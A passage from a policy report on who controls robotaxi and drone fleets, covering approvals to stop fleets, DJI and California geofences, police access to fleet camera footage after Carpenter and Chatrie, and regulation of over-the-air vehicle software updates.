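The accounts of the December pause do not identify who at Waymo gave the order or how many people had to approve it. Lurie dealt directly with the co-chief executive, but Waymo may have been able to order the pause without her. The company has a committee that reviews possible safety defects, which is a different job from approving orders to the fleet. Little is publicly known about how Baidu approves such orders either. If the rumour about its engineers is true, a routine technical task was enough to stop at least 100 cars.

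The table gives the smallest group that each act would probably need, inferred from how the systems work. A company may require more people.

| Act | Who must cooperate | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the cars | Someone with access to fleet-wide commands | Remote staff, or police and tow crews |
| Send them to one place | Whoever runs dispatch | The same people, more slowly once the streets are full |
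| Withdraw them | Whoever can close the service | Only the company |
| Lock out owners | Someone with access to the locking system | The company, or a technician who can bypass the lock |

In 2010, one man disabled or set off the horns of more than 100 cars through a system older and simpler than a robotaxi fleet's. A used-car dealer in Austin, Texas, had laid him off, and he used a former colleague's login to get into the system that disabled the cars of customers who fell behind on their payments. A large robotaxi operator probably controls access better than the dealer did.

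Safety is a good reason to keep the number of approvals low. If a fleet starts driving into floodwater, someone on the night shift has to be able to stop it within minutes, and people could die if a rule required five signatures first. A company could sensibly let one person order its cars to pull over and park, but require several people to approve an order that stops them in traffic or sends many empty cars to the same street.

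Employees would notice a mass stoppage at once, since remote agents would see requests pile up and hotline staff would hear from the police. They could refuse to go along with it, but that might not help much. Taxi drivers who change their minds about a blockade can drive away, whereas robotaxis would stay where they are even if the company's staff walked out in protest.

Requiring a second person's approval would guard well against a rogue employee or a stolen login, but less well against a chief executive, who can usually replace an employee who refuses.

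## Geofences and firmware limits on where machines may go

A geofence is a software boundary that keeps a machine inside or outside a given area. Makers have used geofences to keep drones away from airports, and robotaxi companies use them to keep cars inside the districts they have permission to serve. If a geofence keeps a fleet out of a street, an order to send the fleet there will fail. How well this protects people from coercion depends mostly on who can change the geofence.

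### Map, position and rule

A geofence needs a stored map, a position fix and a rule. The map holds the boundaries, usually as circles or polygons and sometimes with a height limit. The position fix places the machine on the map, and for most drones it comes from navigation satellites. The rule sets what happens at the boundary. A drone might show its pilot a message, stop in mid-air or not take off, and a car might try to pull over.

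For a circular zone, the software compares the machine's distance from the centre with the radius. For a polygon, it can extend a straight line outwards from the machine and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. If the number is odd, the machine is inside. The software also needs a margin, because position fixes are never exact and machines take time to stop. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, it has to start braking 27.5 metres before the boundary.

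The maker normally controls both the geofence map and the rule for applying it. It can change the map with a small data update, while a new rule may need new firmware. An owner can sometimes delay either update. Neither the maker nor the owner controls the navigation satellites, and someone who jams or imitates their signals can mislead a drone about its location. Robotaxis are harder to mislead because they also compare what their sensors detect with a detailed street map.

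Geofences also differ in how much they leave to the user. Some only mark a restricted area on the pilot's map. Others issue a warning that the pilot has to dismiss before flying on. A hard lock stops the machine unless the maker agrees to unlock it. Map markings and warnings don't stop a user who intends harm. A hard lock might, but it also gives the maker power over users who have done nothing wrong.

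### DJI's locks

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. One estimate, cited in Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, puts its share at 90%, so its geofences determined where most hobbyists could fly. No regulator had required these geofences. DJI first set them around airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016. Its restricted zones came to include military bases, prisons and nuclear power plants.

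In spring 2017, reports appeared that DJI had also locked its drones out of large parts of Iraq and Syria, including the area around Mosul, where the Islamic State was dropping bombs from quadcopters. A private company had apparently decided who could fly its drones in a war. It is hard to tell whether the locks saved anyone, because the battle for Mosul was already about six months old and drones without the update would have kept their old maps. The locks would also have affected Iraqi troops, who flew some of the same models.

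By 2017 hobbyists were sharing ways to remove DJI's limits, and some businesses removed them for a fee. The limits probably worked best on pilots who didn't know the rules or had no strong reason to break them.

DJI began replacing its geofence locks with warnings in January 2024, in Britain and in EU countries including Belgium, Germany and France, according to DJI (2025). It made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) reported that a pilot who flies into a former restricted zone there now gets an alert and can keep flying.

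One reason DJI gives is that the old arrangement delayed public safety agencies during lifesaving work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve some flights near airports instantly through an automated system, but a pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request and issue an unlocking licence. DJI also argues that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and that its airport zones followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's map. It denies that politics played any part in the decision.

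DJI also claims that the system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of the unlocking licence. If a drone will not fly until the company approves, the company is enforcing a restriction, even if it meant to educate the pilot.

Critics worried most about drones that weigh less than 250 grams. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that their pilots can switch off Remote ID, the signal that identifies a drone in flight, so removing the locks took away the other safeguard. It cites a small DJI drone that damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put the plane out of service. The FBI said it would have to use "investigative means" to find the pilot. The collision shows that the old system had not kept every drone out of dangerous airspace, but not that removing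 the locks did harm, because it happened the week before DJI removed them in the US.

DJI says the earlier change in Europe brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. No one appears to have independently compared drone incursions before and after the change, in Europe or the United States. It is therefore still unclear whether the locks prevented many incursions.

DJI made the US change through its flight apps, and pilots had to click "Update" to receive the new map. The company could presumably bring the locks back the same way, though owners would have less reason to install that update.

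### Robotaxi service areas

A robotaxi's service area is a geofence that the car must stay inside rather than outside. The California motor vehicle department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, requires each company to describe where and in what conditions its cars will drive themselves, and to certify that they are "designed to be incapable" of doing so anywhere else.

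A company needs the DMV's approval to expand the area where its cars may drive. When it applies to change the terms of its permit, it must update its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe) and normally test them for at least 25,000 miles. It must also give local authorities a list of every public road the cars will use.

But the service area confines the cars only while the company keeps the boundary in their software. Waymo changed its operating limits across its fleet in a day to avoid floods, and it could probably widen its service area as quickly if it ignored the law. People would soon notice driverless cars in a town that had never had them, and the company would risk its permit. So the service area is a fairly good safeguard, though mostly a legal one, against a company with a business to protect.

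A service area also does little to prevent a blockade inside it. A company that wanted to surround a courthouse in central San Francisco would already have permission to drive there. A cap on the number of cars would do more. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department may now limit a company's fleet size, location and speed when public safety requires it.

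The state requires the maker to prevent a privately owned car from driving itself on public roads until it has the latest available updates. The maker's education plan for buyers must also explain that self-driving depends on the maker keeping its state permit. Both rules have good safety reasons, since an outdated car might not recognise a changed road layout or obey a new traffic law. But an owner who distrusts an update cannot decline it and keep using the self-driving system.

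### Two minutes to redirect a fleet

California also lets emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), police officers, dispatchers and other emergency officials can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies a place by its address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official must state how long the closure will last and can extend it if necessary. The duty covers driverless trucks as well as robotaxis.

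The company has two minutes to issue the instruction, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. Commenters said the DMV's draft definition of the "avoidance area" required more than the law did. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department agreed and revised the wording to match the law. The department's press release still says that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter, and that a company whose cars break the restriction could temporarily lose its permit.

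A car on a jammed street may be unable to leave, however quickly the company tells it to. During San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, removing some robotaxis took three or four hours because the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The city had planned a geofence for that event too. A geofence can keep cars out of the crowd but may leave more of them in the queues outside.

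An agency also has to prepare before it can use the emergency power. The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, describes the geofencing as "opt-in". Once an agency gives notice that it wants to send these messages, the company has up to 30 business days, or about six weeks, to explain how to send them. An agency that gave notice on the first possible day might have waited until mid-August.

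No official appears to have publicly confirmed using the power since then. The best-known robotaxi closure of the autumn was planned for San Francisco's Fleet Week air show and ship visits. Robotaxis had to stay out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on 9–11 October, while taxis and Uber and Lyft drivers could still enter, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the limits covered Waymo and Zoox, and that the city had often used geofences for other big events, such as the Outside Lands music festival.

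The emergency law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", so it would not have covered Fleet Week, whose dates the city knew in advance. It is unclear whether the companies agreed to the closure or had to accept it.

California has since passed another law, SB 1246, which sets local penalties for companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes. It also requires them to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the law will not take effect until July 2028. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

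### Who should control the boundary?

DJI's history is a good argument for letting makers set limits. The company put geofences around airports when many countries had few drone rules, without waiting for legislation. A maker's limits can also restrain the companies that operate its machines. If a maker blocks its drones from flying over a prison, a delivery company that buys them can't send them there unless it defeats the block or persuades the maker to lift it.

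A maker could use the same lock to coerce its customers, for example by threatening to close a city to a delivery company's drones unless the company signed a new contract. Security researchers say that the Polish manufacturer Newag hid geofences in its trains that disabled them after visits to rival workshops. Newag denies this. DJI is not known to have made such threats, but even an agency with permission to fly from the FAA, the public body responsible for the airspace, had to wait for DJI's approval.

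The table compares what a maker, a user and a public authority could do with control over a boundary.

| Who controls it | Useful for | Possible abuse | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Keeping careless users out of dangerous places | Shutting customers out of places where they need to work, or lifting a limit for a favoured one | Owners may refuse updates or buy from someone else |
| User | Flying with official permission, without waiting for the maker | Entering closed areas to spy, threaten or obstruct | Punishment afterwards, if police can identify the user |
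| Public authority | Clearing the scene of a fire or shooting | Keeping people away from a protest, or punishing a company it dislikes | Legal limits on the power, and the courts |

Officials could abuse California's emergency geofencing power only in limited ways. A geofencing message can only send cars away, so the police could not use one to build a blockade. They could use one to stop robotaxis from taking people to a demonstration, and the two-minute deadline gives a company little time to check whether the emergency is real. The law sets no maximum size or duration for the closed area. For now the harm would be small, because people could still arrive by bus, by taxi or on foot.

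Public control of the boundary seems the safest of the three, provided the authority publishes its closures and someone can challenge them. The maker would still have to put the boundary into the machines. DJI's US map now shows pilots the FAA's zones, but DJI no longer enforces them.

A company that writes the driving software and owns the fleet is in effect both maker and user, so no lock set by a separate maker could stop it. A public order to leave an area also has to pass through the company's own systems. If a robotaxi company were blocking a hospital on purpose, the city would have to send its emergency message to that same company. Vermeer and colleagues propose keep-away receivers that would let a site signal the cars directly, but these would work only if the company could not program the cars to ignore them.

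## What fleet cameras record and how police obtain it

A robotaxi films its passengers and everyone it passes, even on an ordinary trip inside its permitted area. US police already use the recordings as evidence. An operator could also search them, for instance to find out what a critic or an official has been doing.

### Cameras and trip records

Waymo's cars have as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). Waymo (2026) says in its privacy policy, last updated on 25 August, that it records video inside the car during trips. It records sound only during calls with support staff or when a rider switches on the microphones. Microphones outside the car detect sirens, and Waymo says it has safeguards to limit how much speech they collect.

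The trip records may reveal more than the video. Waymo stores each rider's name, payment details, route, and pickup and drop-off points, and it collects the location of the rider's phone during the trip. It uses this information to infer which places the rider often visits. If an employer pays for a ride, Waymo may tell the employer when and where it began and ended.

Delivery robots film pedestrians from closer range than cars do, but they carry no passengers, so most of their footage isn't linked to names. Delivery drones commonly use downward-facing cameras to navigate or to check that a drop-off spot is clear, and these cameras can see into back gardens that are hidden from cars. Robot and drone delivery companies also know who ordered what, and to which address.

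A privately owned Tesla can film its surroundings while parked, and it usually saves the footage to a drive inside the car, so police who want it often go to the owner rather than to Tesla. Jacobs reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* that officers have even towed Teslas to preserve recordings. Tesla can also collect clips from cars whose owners have agreed to share data.

### How long footage lasts, and who can watch it

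Waymo's policy sets no fixed period for keeping footage, though the company promises not to keep personal information longer than "reasonably necessary". It keeps names and trip histories while an account is active, and may keep other information to settle disputes, conduct investigations or improve its products.

In January 2026 a burglar took clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo. Police did not file a warrant until April, and by then Waymo no longer had the video from inside the car, only exterior video with the faces blurred. Police got no useful leads from the rider's account either. Waymo therefore kept the interior video for about three months at most, and possibly only days.

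According to FindLaw, Waymo employees can watch recorded footage, and remote operators can sometimes watch live. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* lists reasons for filming riders, including finding lost items, helping in an emergency and checking that riders follow the rules. Waymo's privacy policy doesn't specify which employees may search the recordings or who has to approve a search.

Waymo says it does not use facial recognition and did not design its exterior cameras to identify people. This protects passers-by more than riders, whom Waymo can usually identify from their accounts. The company could also reverse this choice, since the cameras already record faces.

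### From a phone call to a warrant

US police can obtain a company's records in several ways. The table lists them from the least demanding to the most.

| Route | What police need | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary handover | Nothing; the company may call them first | Yes |
| Emergency request | A claim that someone is in danger | Usually |
| Subpoena | A connection to an investigation | It can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand |
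| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause | It can dispute the scope, but otherwise has to comply |
| Warrant for a place and time | The same, but without a named suspect | The same |

Companies can often hand over footage voluntarily because the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts the government, not companies acting on their own. Some other laws restrict what companies may disclose. A company has reason to cooperate when it is the victim of a crime. According to press reports from 2023, Serve Robotics gave Los Angeles police footage from a delivery robot that two men had tried to steal.

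In an emergency, the company has to decide quickly whether to disclose data, often with only the officer's account of the situation. The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes the robotaxi company Cruise as saying it disclosed data without legal process when doing so could help someone in "imminent danger". Uber's *Guidelines for law enforcement* describes a similar procedure in which staff may ask the police for missing details.

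A subpoena is a formal demand for records that does not require probable cause, which is good reason to believe a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Waymo says it generally requires police to have a warrant or court order. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* points out that many court orders lack the protections of a warrant, and that police might use such an order to get routes and payment data that identify a passenger.

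A San Francisco police sergeant investigating the 2021 murder of Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver, noticed on local surveillance video that Waymo cars had been passing at about the time the suspect's car was in the area. He got a warrant for hours of their footage, and Waymo supplied it. But the cars had not filmed the suspect's vehicle, and prosecutors won a conviction without the footage. In Mesa, Arizona, Waymo footage contradicted a teenager's report that a man had tried to force her into his car, and the detective closed the case.

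The Star counted nine warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, by mid-2023, and one for Cruise footage. Judges may have sealed others. In two of the San Francisco warrants, police tried to get around Waymo's blurring by asking for "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings. The San Francisco police department had told officers in a training document that it had already used such footage several times, according to Route Fifty's *Autonomous Vehicle Camera Footage Could Aid Police Investigations* (2022). The department denied using the cars to watch people secretly.

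Those counts are old, and Waymo's fleet is much larger now. Newer figures are less useful. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. NPR says this total includes Waymo but gives no separate figure, and many of the requests presumably had nothing to do with cars.

Police don't always get the footage they request. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that officers around Phoenix repeatedly asked for video of hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars and never received it. This is one report from a small local outlet, but it is consistent with Waymo's insistence on a warrant or court order.

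Police can also ask for footage without knowing whether any exists. In Chandler, near Phoenix, a detective got a warrant requiring Waymo to search its database for any car that had been near a collision when it happened, and to preserve the video. Phoenix New Times reports that one car had filmed a vehicle matching the suspect's. This is a powerful way for police to use a fleet because the detective needed only a place and a time.

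### Carpenter and Chatrie

The US Supreme Court has ruled on a similar kind of search, the geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. These warrants have little to do with the geofences that keep cars out of a street.

Under the third-party doctrine, American courts long held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Without a warrant, investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. It did not decide whether obtaining only a few hours of records would also be a search.

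The answer came from a robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Police knew that the robber seemed to be talking on a phone, but not who he was. They obtained a warrant for Google's location records, which U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes in three steps:

1. Google would give police anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
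2. Police would narrow the list, and Google would show where the remaining phones had gone, inside and outside the area, over two hours.
3. Police would narrow the list again, and Google would supply names and phone numbers.

According to Jacobs, in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, the first step produced 19 users and the last produced three, including Okello Chatrie. An appeals court found that police had not conducted a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of data with Google.

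On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, said that people can reasonably expect privacy in records of their phone's location, even when police ask a technology company for records covering only a short period. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but regarded the records as Chatrie's property, as Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) explains.

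The ruling did not free Chatrie or ban geofence warrants. Police had a warrant in his case, and the Court left lower courts to decide whether it was valid. For this reason, Samuel Alito, in dissent, accused the majority of "striking a pose" as a champion of privacy (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). Chatrie's lawyers had warned that police could draw the same kind of geofence around a church or a political rally.

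The closest equivalent for a robotaxi company would be a demand for the names of everyone its cars dropped off near a rally. Police probably need a warrant for that now, though a court might distinguish a taxi booking from a phone that reports its location every two minutes. It is less clear that they need one for video of the street, because courts have traditionally given people little protection from being seen in public. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, told Scientific American that *Chatrie* "plants the seeds" for requiring warrants for other mass surveillance, such as city camera networks. The Supreme Court has not yet settled whether the Chandler kind of search requires a warrant.

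*Chatrie* also does not stop a company from volunteering its records. If Waymo stopped insisting on legal process, police might get footage of passers-by just by asking for it.

### The British rules

In Britain, people filmed on the street by a Waymo car can use a Waymo form to request a copy of the footage or ask the company to erase the data. They must specify exactly where and when the car passed, and the copy is a blurred clip of about 30 seconds. Someone who suspected that a company was watching her would therefore need to know where its cars had been, and each request would give her only about half a minute of footage.

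Companies in the UK normally have to weigh their own interests against those of the people they film. They don't have to do this when they use personal data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime, which the law treats as a "recognised legitimate interest". Police can ask a company for footage informally or apply to a judge for an order. British law gives people who are filmed more rights against the company than most Americans have, but it may not make it much harder for police to get the footage.

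### Ring and Flock

Police have had easier access to footage from some fixed cameras, such as Amazon's Ring doorbells. By 2023 thousands of police agencies had joined Ring's Neighbors app, where owners can share video. In 2022 Amazon told Senator Markey that it had given footage to police without the owner's permission 11 times that year, in what it considered emergencies. Amazon has since offered end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from viewing a customer's video. A robotaxi operator could not easily do the same, because it uses its cars' footage to improve their driving and deal with incidents.

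Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Unlike Waymo, Flock lets police search its records themselves, usually without a warrant. In May 2025 a Texas officer looking for a woman who had had an abortion searched data from more than 83,000 cameras across the country. In Kansas, a police chief used the system more than 160 times to track his former girlfriend.

At 29 cameras each, Waymo's 4,488 driverless cars would have about 130,000 cameras, which is more than the Texas officer searched. But all the cameras on one car film the same place, so the fleet covers fewer than 4,500 places at any moment. More importantly, police can search Flock's cameras themselves, whereas a detective has to ask Waymo to search its footage, and Waymo's lawyers can object. If a fleet operator gave police their own search page, officers could search its cars' footage as they do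 Flock's.

### Los Angeles, June 2025

In April 2025 Los Angeles police posted a Waymo driverless car's footage of a hit-and-run to YouTube and asked the public to help identify the driver. The video carried the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", 404 Media's *LAPD publishes crime footage it got from a Waymo driverless car* reported. Police had a warrant for the footage, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless vehicles are newest mass surveillance tool*.

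Two months later, protesters in the city attacked Waymo's cars during demonstrations against federal immigration raids. A company representative counted at least six damaged vehicles, according to *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025). Protesters burned five, and Waymo suspended its downtown service but kept about 300 other cars running elsewhere, according to Jalopnik's *Los Angeles Protestors Torch Waymos In Anti-ICE Action*.

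Some protesters were apparently angry that police could use the cars' video against them, though NPR found no evidence that police did so. People also burn cars in protests for simpler reasons, and an empty car is an easy target. But the belief that the cars are filming for the police can keep people away from a demonstration even if it is false. It can also lead people to destroy the company's cars, which gives the company a commercial reason to be seen refusing police requests.

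### When the company does the watching

In all these cases the state exercises power through a company, and a judge, a defence lawyer or the company's own staff may object. A company that searches its own records for its own purposes needs no warrant. Privacy, stalking and blackmail laws may apply, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if a company breaks its published promises. But someone has to discover the search first, and a rider who uses her right to a copy of her data won't necessarily learn who has looked at it.

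There is strong evidence that companies can watch people and act on what they see. In July 2026 Waymo's systems detected two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a car in San Mateo, California. Waymo disabled the car and called the police, who detained the teenagers and released them to their parents. In September Waymo stopped a car in San Francisco over a suspected firearm, and officers found a loaded assault-style rifle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Most people would probably want a taxi driver to do the same, but these cases show that Waymo can observe a particular car, decide what its riders are doing and halt the trip within minutes.

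There is also good evidence that employees misuse recordings. Reuters reported in April 2023 that groups of Tesla workers had shared images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. They included images of a naked man approaching a car, a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle, and the inside of a garage that turned out to be Elon Musk's. Seven former employees said that their software could show where a recording was made.

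Reuters based its account of the sharing on interviews with nine former employees, but could not obtain the images or establish how widespread the practice was. The FTC brought a firmer case against Ring the same year, alleging that one employee had watched thousands of videos of at least 81 women in private parts of their homes. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The employees in both cases seem to have acted out of curiosity or sexual interest, and neither company was trying to influence the people on film.

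The best evidence that a company would look up its critics comes from firms without robot fleets. In 2014 a manager at Uber in New York tracked a journalist's ride without her permission. Uber later used a tool called Greyball, which drew on customer data, to identify and avoid city inspectors. In 2022 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had used journalists' location data to look for the source of leaks. A robotaxi company holds video as well as similar trip records.

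No robotaxi or delivery company is known to have searched its recordings for footage of a critic or an official. This is only weak evidence that none has, because the target of a careful search would notice nothing unless the company made a threat or an employee talked.

Old footage would often miss such a target, as it missed the car in the Yusufi case. Suppose Waymo cars pass a house at random, once every 48 minutes on average. The chance that at least one passes during a doorstep visit of *d* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*d*/48), or about 4% for a two-minute visit and 19% for a ten-minute one. But an operator that wanted to watch the house could send an empty car past every five minutes, which would film every visit of five minutes or more. Each trip would use ordinary dispatch, and the neighbours might well not notice on a street where robotaxis are common.

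## Who checks software updates sent to vehicles

An operator can use a car's existing software to send it empty past someone's house, but would usually have to send an update to make it do something new. Makers in Europe and China are accountable to an authority for their updates, while American makers mostly decide for themselves what to release. No official in any of these places routinely reads the code before it reaches the cars.

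### From the engineers to the road

Engineers first turn an update's code into a build, a version that a car can install. They test the build in simulation and on a few cars, and a manager or committee approves it. The company then signs it and sends it out in stages, so that a fault shows up in some cars before it reaches the rest.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA about school buses describes one faulty update and its correction in unusual detail. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The change unintentionally caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out.

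| Date (2025) | What Waymo did | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August to mid-September | Released the software and sent it to most of the fleet | No federal approval needed |
| 22 September | Noticed, through its own monitoring, a car that passed a school bus | No citation |
| From 25 September | Began to see more such cases | The first of 12 citations |
| October | Found the cause and wrote a correction | NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October |
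| 30 October | A safety committee approved the correction | No federal approval needed |
| 5–17 November | Sent the correction to all 3,067 cars | Any change in how the cars drove |
| 10 December | Filed a recall report | A public description of the fault and the correction |

Police officers and bus drivers could see what the software did on the road, but the public did not learn what had changed in it until more than three weeks after the last car received the correction.

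### Regulations 155 and 156

The European Union, Britain, Japan and some other countries require type approval for cars. An authority examines a model's documents and tests sample vehicles, and the maker may then sell every car built to the same design. Two UN regulations extend type approval to software.

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts talks on vehicle rules, requires a vehicle maker to have a management system for finding and reducing the risk of cyberattacks, including after the cars are on the road. An approval authority, or a testing body it has appointed, audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It can check the system again at any time. For each model, it also reviews the maker's documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker has rated as high. Other countries' authorities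 can study the approval and object to it.

The regulation requires the maker to assess threats to its cars, and lists employees who abuse their access as one of them. But the defences it requires, like other defences against hackers, do little to restrain the maker's own management.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires carmakers to have a second audited system, this one for managing software updates. Before each update, the maker must work out which cars can safely take it and whether it affects anything the authority has approved. It must also record the update's purpose, the systems it changes and the tests it passed, and show this record to the authority on request. The software company itemis points out that the regulation covers updates made by wire in a workshop as well as those sent over the air. It would therefore still apply under RAND's proposal for wired-only updates.

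An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software to an approval. In an example from the certification company UL, the identifier for steering software starts with "RX79", because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, followed by a number the maker assigns to that version. The maker keeps a register of the software each identifier covers, with data that work like a fingerprint. An inspector can use the fingerprint to check whether a car is running the declared software, but not to find out what the software does.

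An update that adds a menu to the car's screen normally needs no new approval, but one that changes how the car steers or brakes may need it if the change affects whether the car meets the rules or makes the approval documents out of date. In that case, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one before the maker can send the update to cars already on the road.

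A recent Tesla update shows that a maker can change even a car's crash protection by software. 24 Chasa's *Проблем с въздушните възглавници на Tesla Model 3* reports that more than 131,000 cars worldwide might not fully meet the legal requirements for protection in a side impact. Tesla is correcting this over the air by changing how the side airbags deploy, which is central to what an authority approves. Tesla had been building the affected cars for almost two years, so neither type approval nor the company's own checks had caught the problem early.

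Cars can keep receiving software updates for years after their maker stops producing the model. Officials are still working out which authority the maker must answer to during that time. The question appears in a 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### Recalls in the United States

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA can test cars, demand information and order a recall, but it does not approve updates in advance. A carmaker must report a safety defect, or a failure to meet a standard, within five working days of deciding that one exists, so it has a good deal of influence over when the five days begin.

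Tesla quickly fixed nearly all of the 218,868 cars in a 2026 recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), engineers learned on 10 April that a software version could leave the rear-view camera's screen blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. Tesla stopped sending out that version the same day and sent a corrected one on 11 April. It decided on 27 April that the cars had not met a federal standard, and first reported this to NHTSA on 4 May. By 21 May, when it filed an amended report, over 99.92% of the cars had the correction, which leaves at most 175 without it.

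Waymo took longer to fix the school bus problem. The correction began to reach cars 44 days after the first known incident and had reached them all after 56. An earlier Waymo recall, of 1,212 cars that could hit gates and chains, took even longer. Waymo finished updating those cars in December 2024 but did not file the recall until May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA had opened an investigation a year before the filing and was discussing the collisions with Waymo during those months.

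When a maker files a recall, NHTSA asks for a description of the remedy, not the code. In its flood recall, Waymo had only restricted where its cars could go, and NHTSA (2026) told it to describe the final remedy in an amended report. These descriptions can be wrong. Waymo reported that it had corrected the school-bus fault, but the NTSB lists further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said the correction was in place.

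### China's filing rule

China requires carmakers to tell the government about updates before sending them. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars, partly to stop makers from using quiet updates in place of recalls. A maker must file each over-the-air update with the ministry. If the update changes technical details that the car's approval depends on, the maker must have the approval amended first. Software that lets the car drive itself, even if a person must be ready to take over, needs the ministry's permission. A mandatory national standard, which has applied to new models since January 2026, adds requirements similar to Regulation 156's.

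If an update corrects a defect, the maker must also treat it as a recall. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Issues Biggest Ever Recall In China* (2026) reports a recall of nearly three million cars. An update will make 2.74 million of them monitor the driver through the cabin camera, because the existing system may not warn inattentive drivers well enough. China's regulator announced the recall before its start date of 25 September, whereas Tesla's camera correction in the United States was already in the cars when NHTSA received the report.

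The ministry therefore has a dated record of what each maker said it was sending. It is less clear how the filing rule applies to robotaxis that operate under local test permits instead of ordinary product approval.

### Driverless cars in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first worldwide rules for cars that drive themselves without a person ready to take over, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Carmakers must have a safety management system and present a safety case. They must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it once it is in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

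The forum adopted these requirements as UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and as a technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 includes rules on data recording, so a car should keep some record of when the system was driving and what happened. China and the United States helped to lead the work on the technical regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country that votes for such a technical regulation has to start its own procedure for adopting it, but does not have to end up with the same rule.

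The US federal government does not yet have a process for approving driving software. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case. For now, states regulate driving software more than the federal government does. California requires a permit and can restrict a fleet, as it did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

### An order to stop at five o'clock

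Suppose a company writes its own driving software and runs a fleet of robotaxis. In a routine update, it includes an instruction for every car to stop where it is at 5 p.m. the following Friday. The company plans to tell the city that morning that it will cancel the instruction if the council drops a new fee.

| Rules | Who outside the company would see it beforehand? | What record would remain? |
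|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Nobody, unless the company declared it or an inspector happened to check | The company's register and description of the update |
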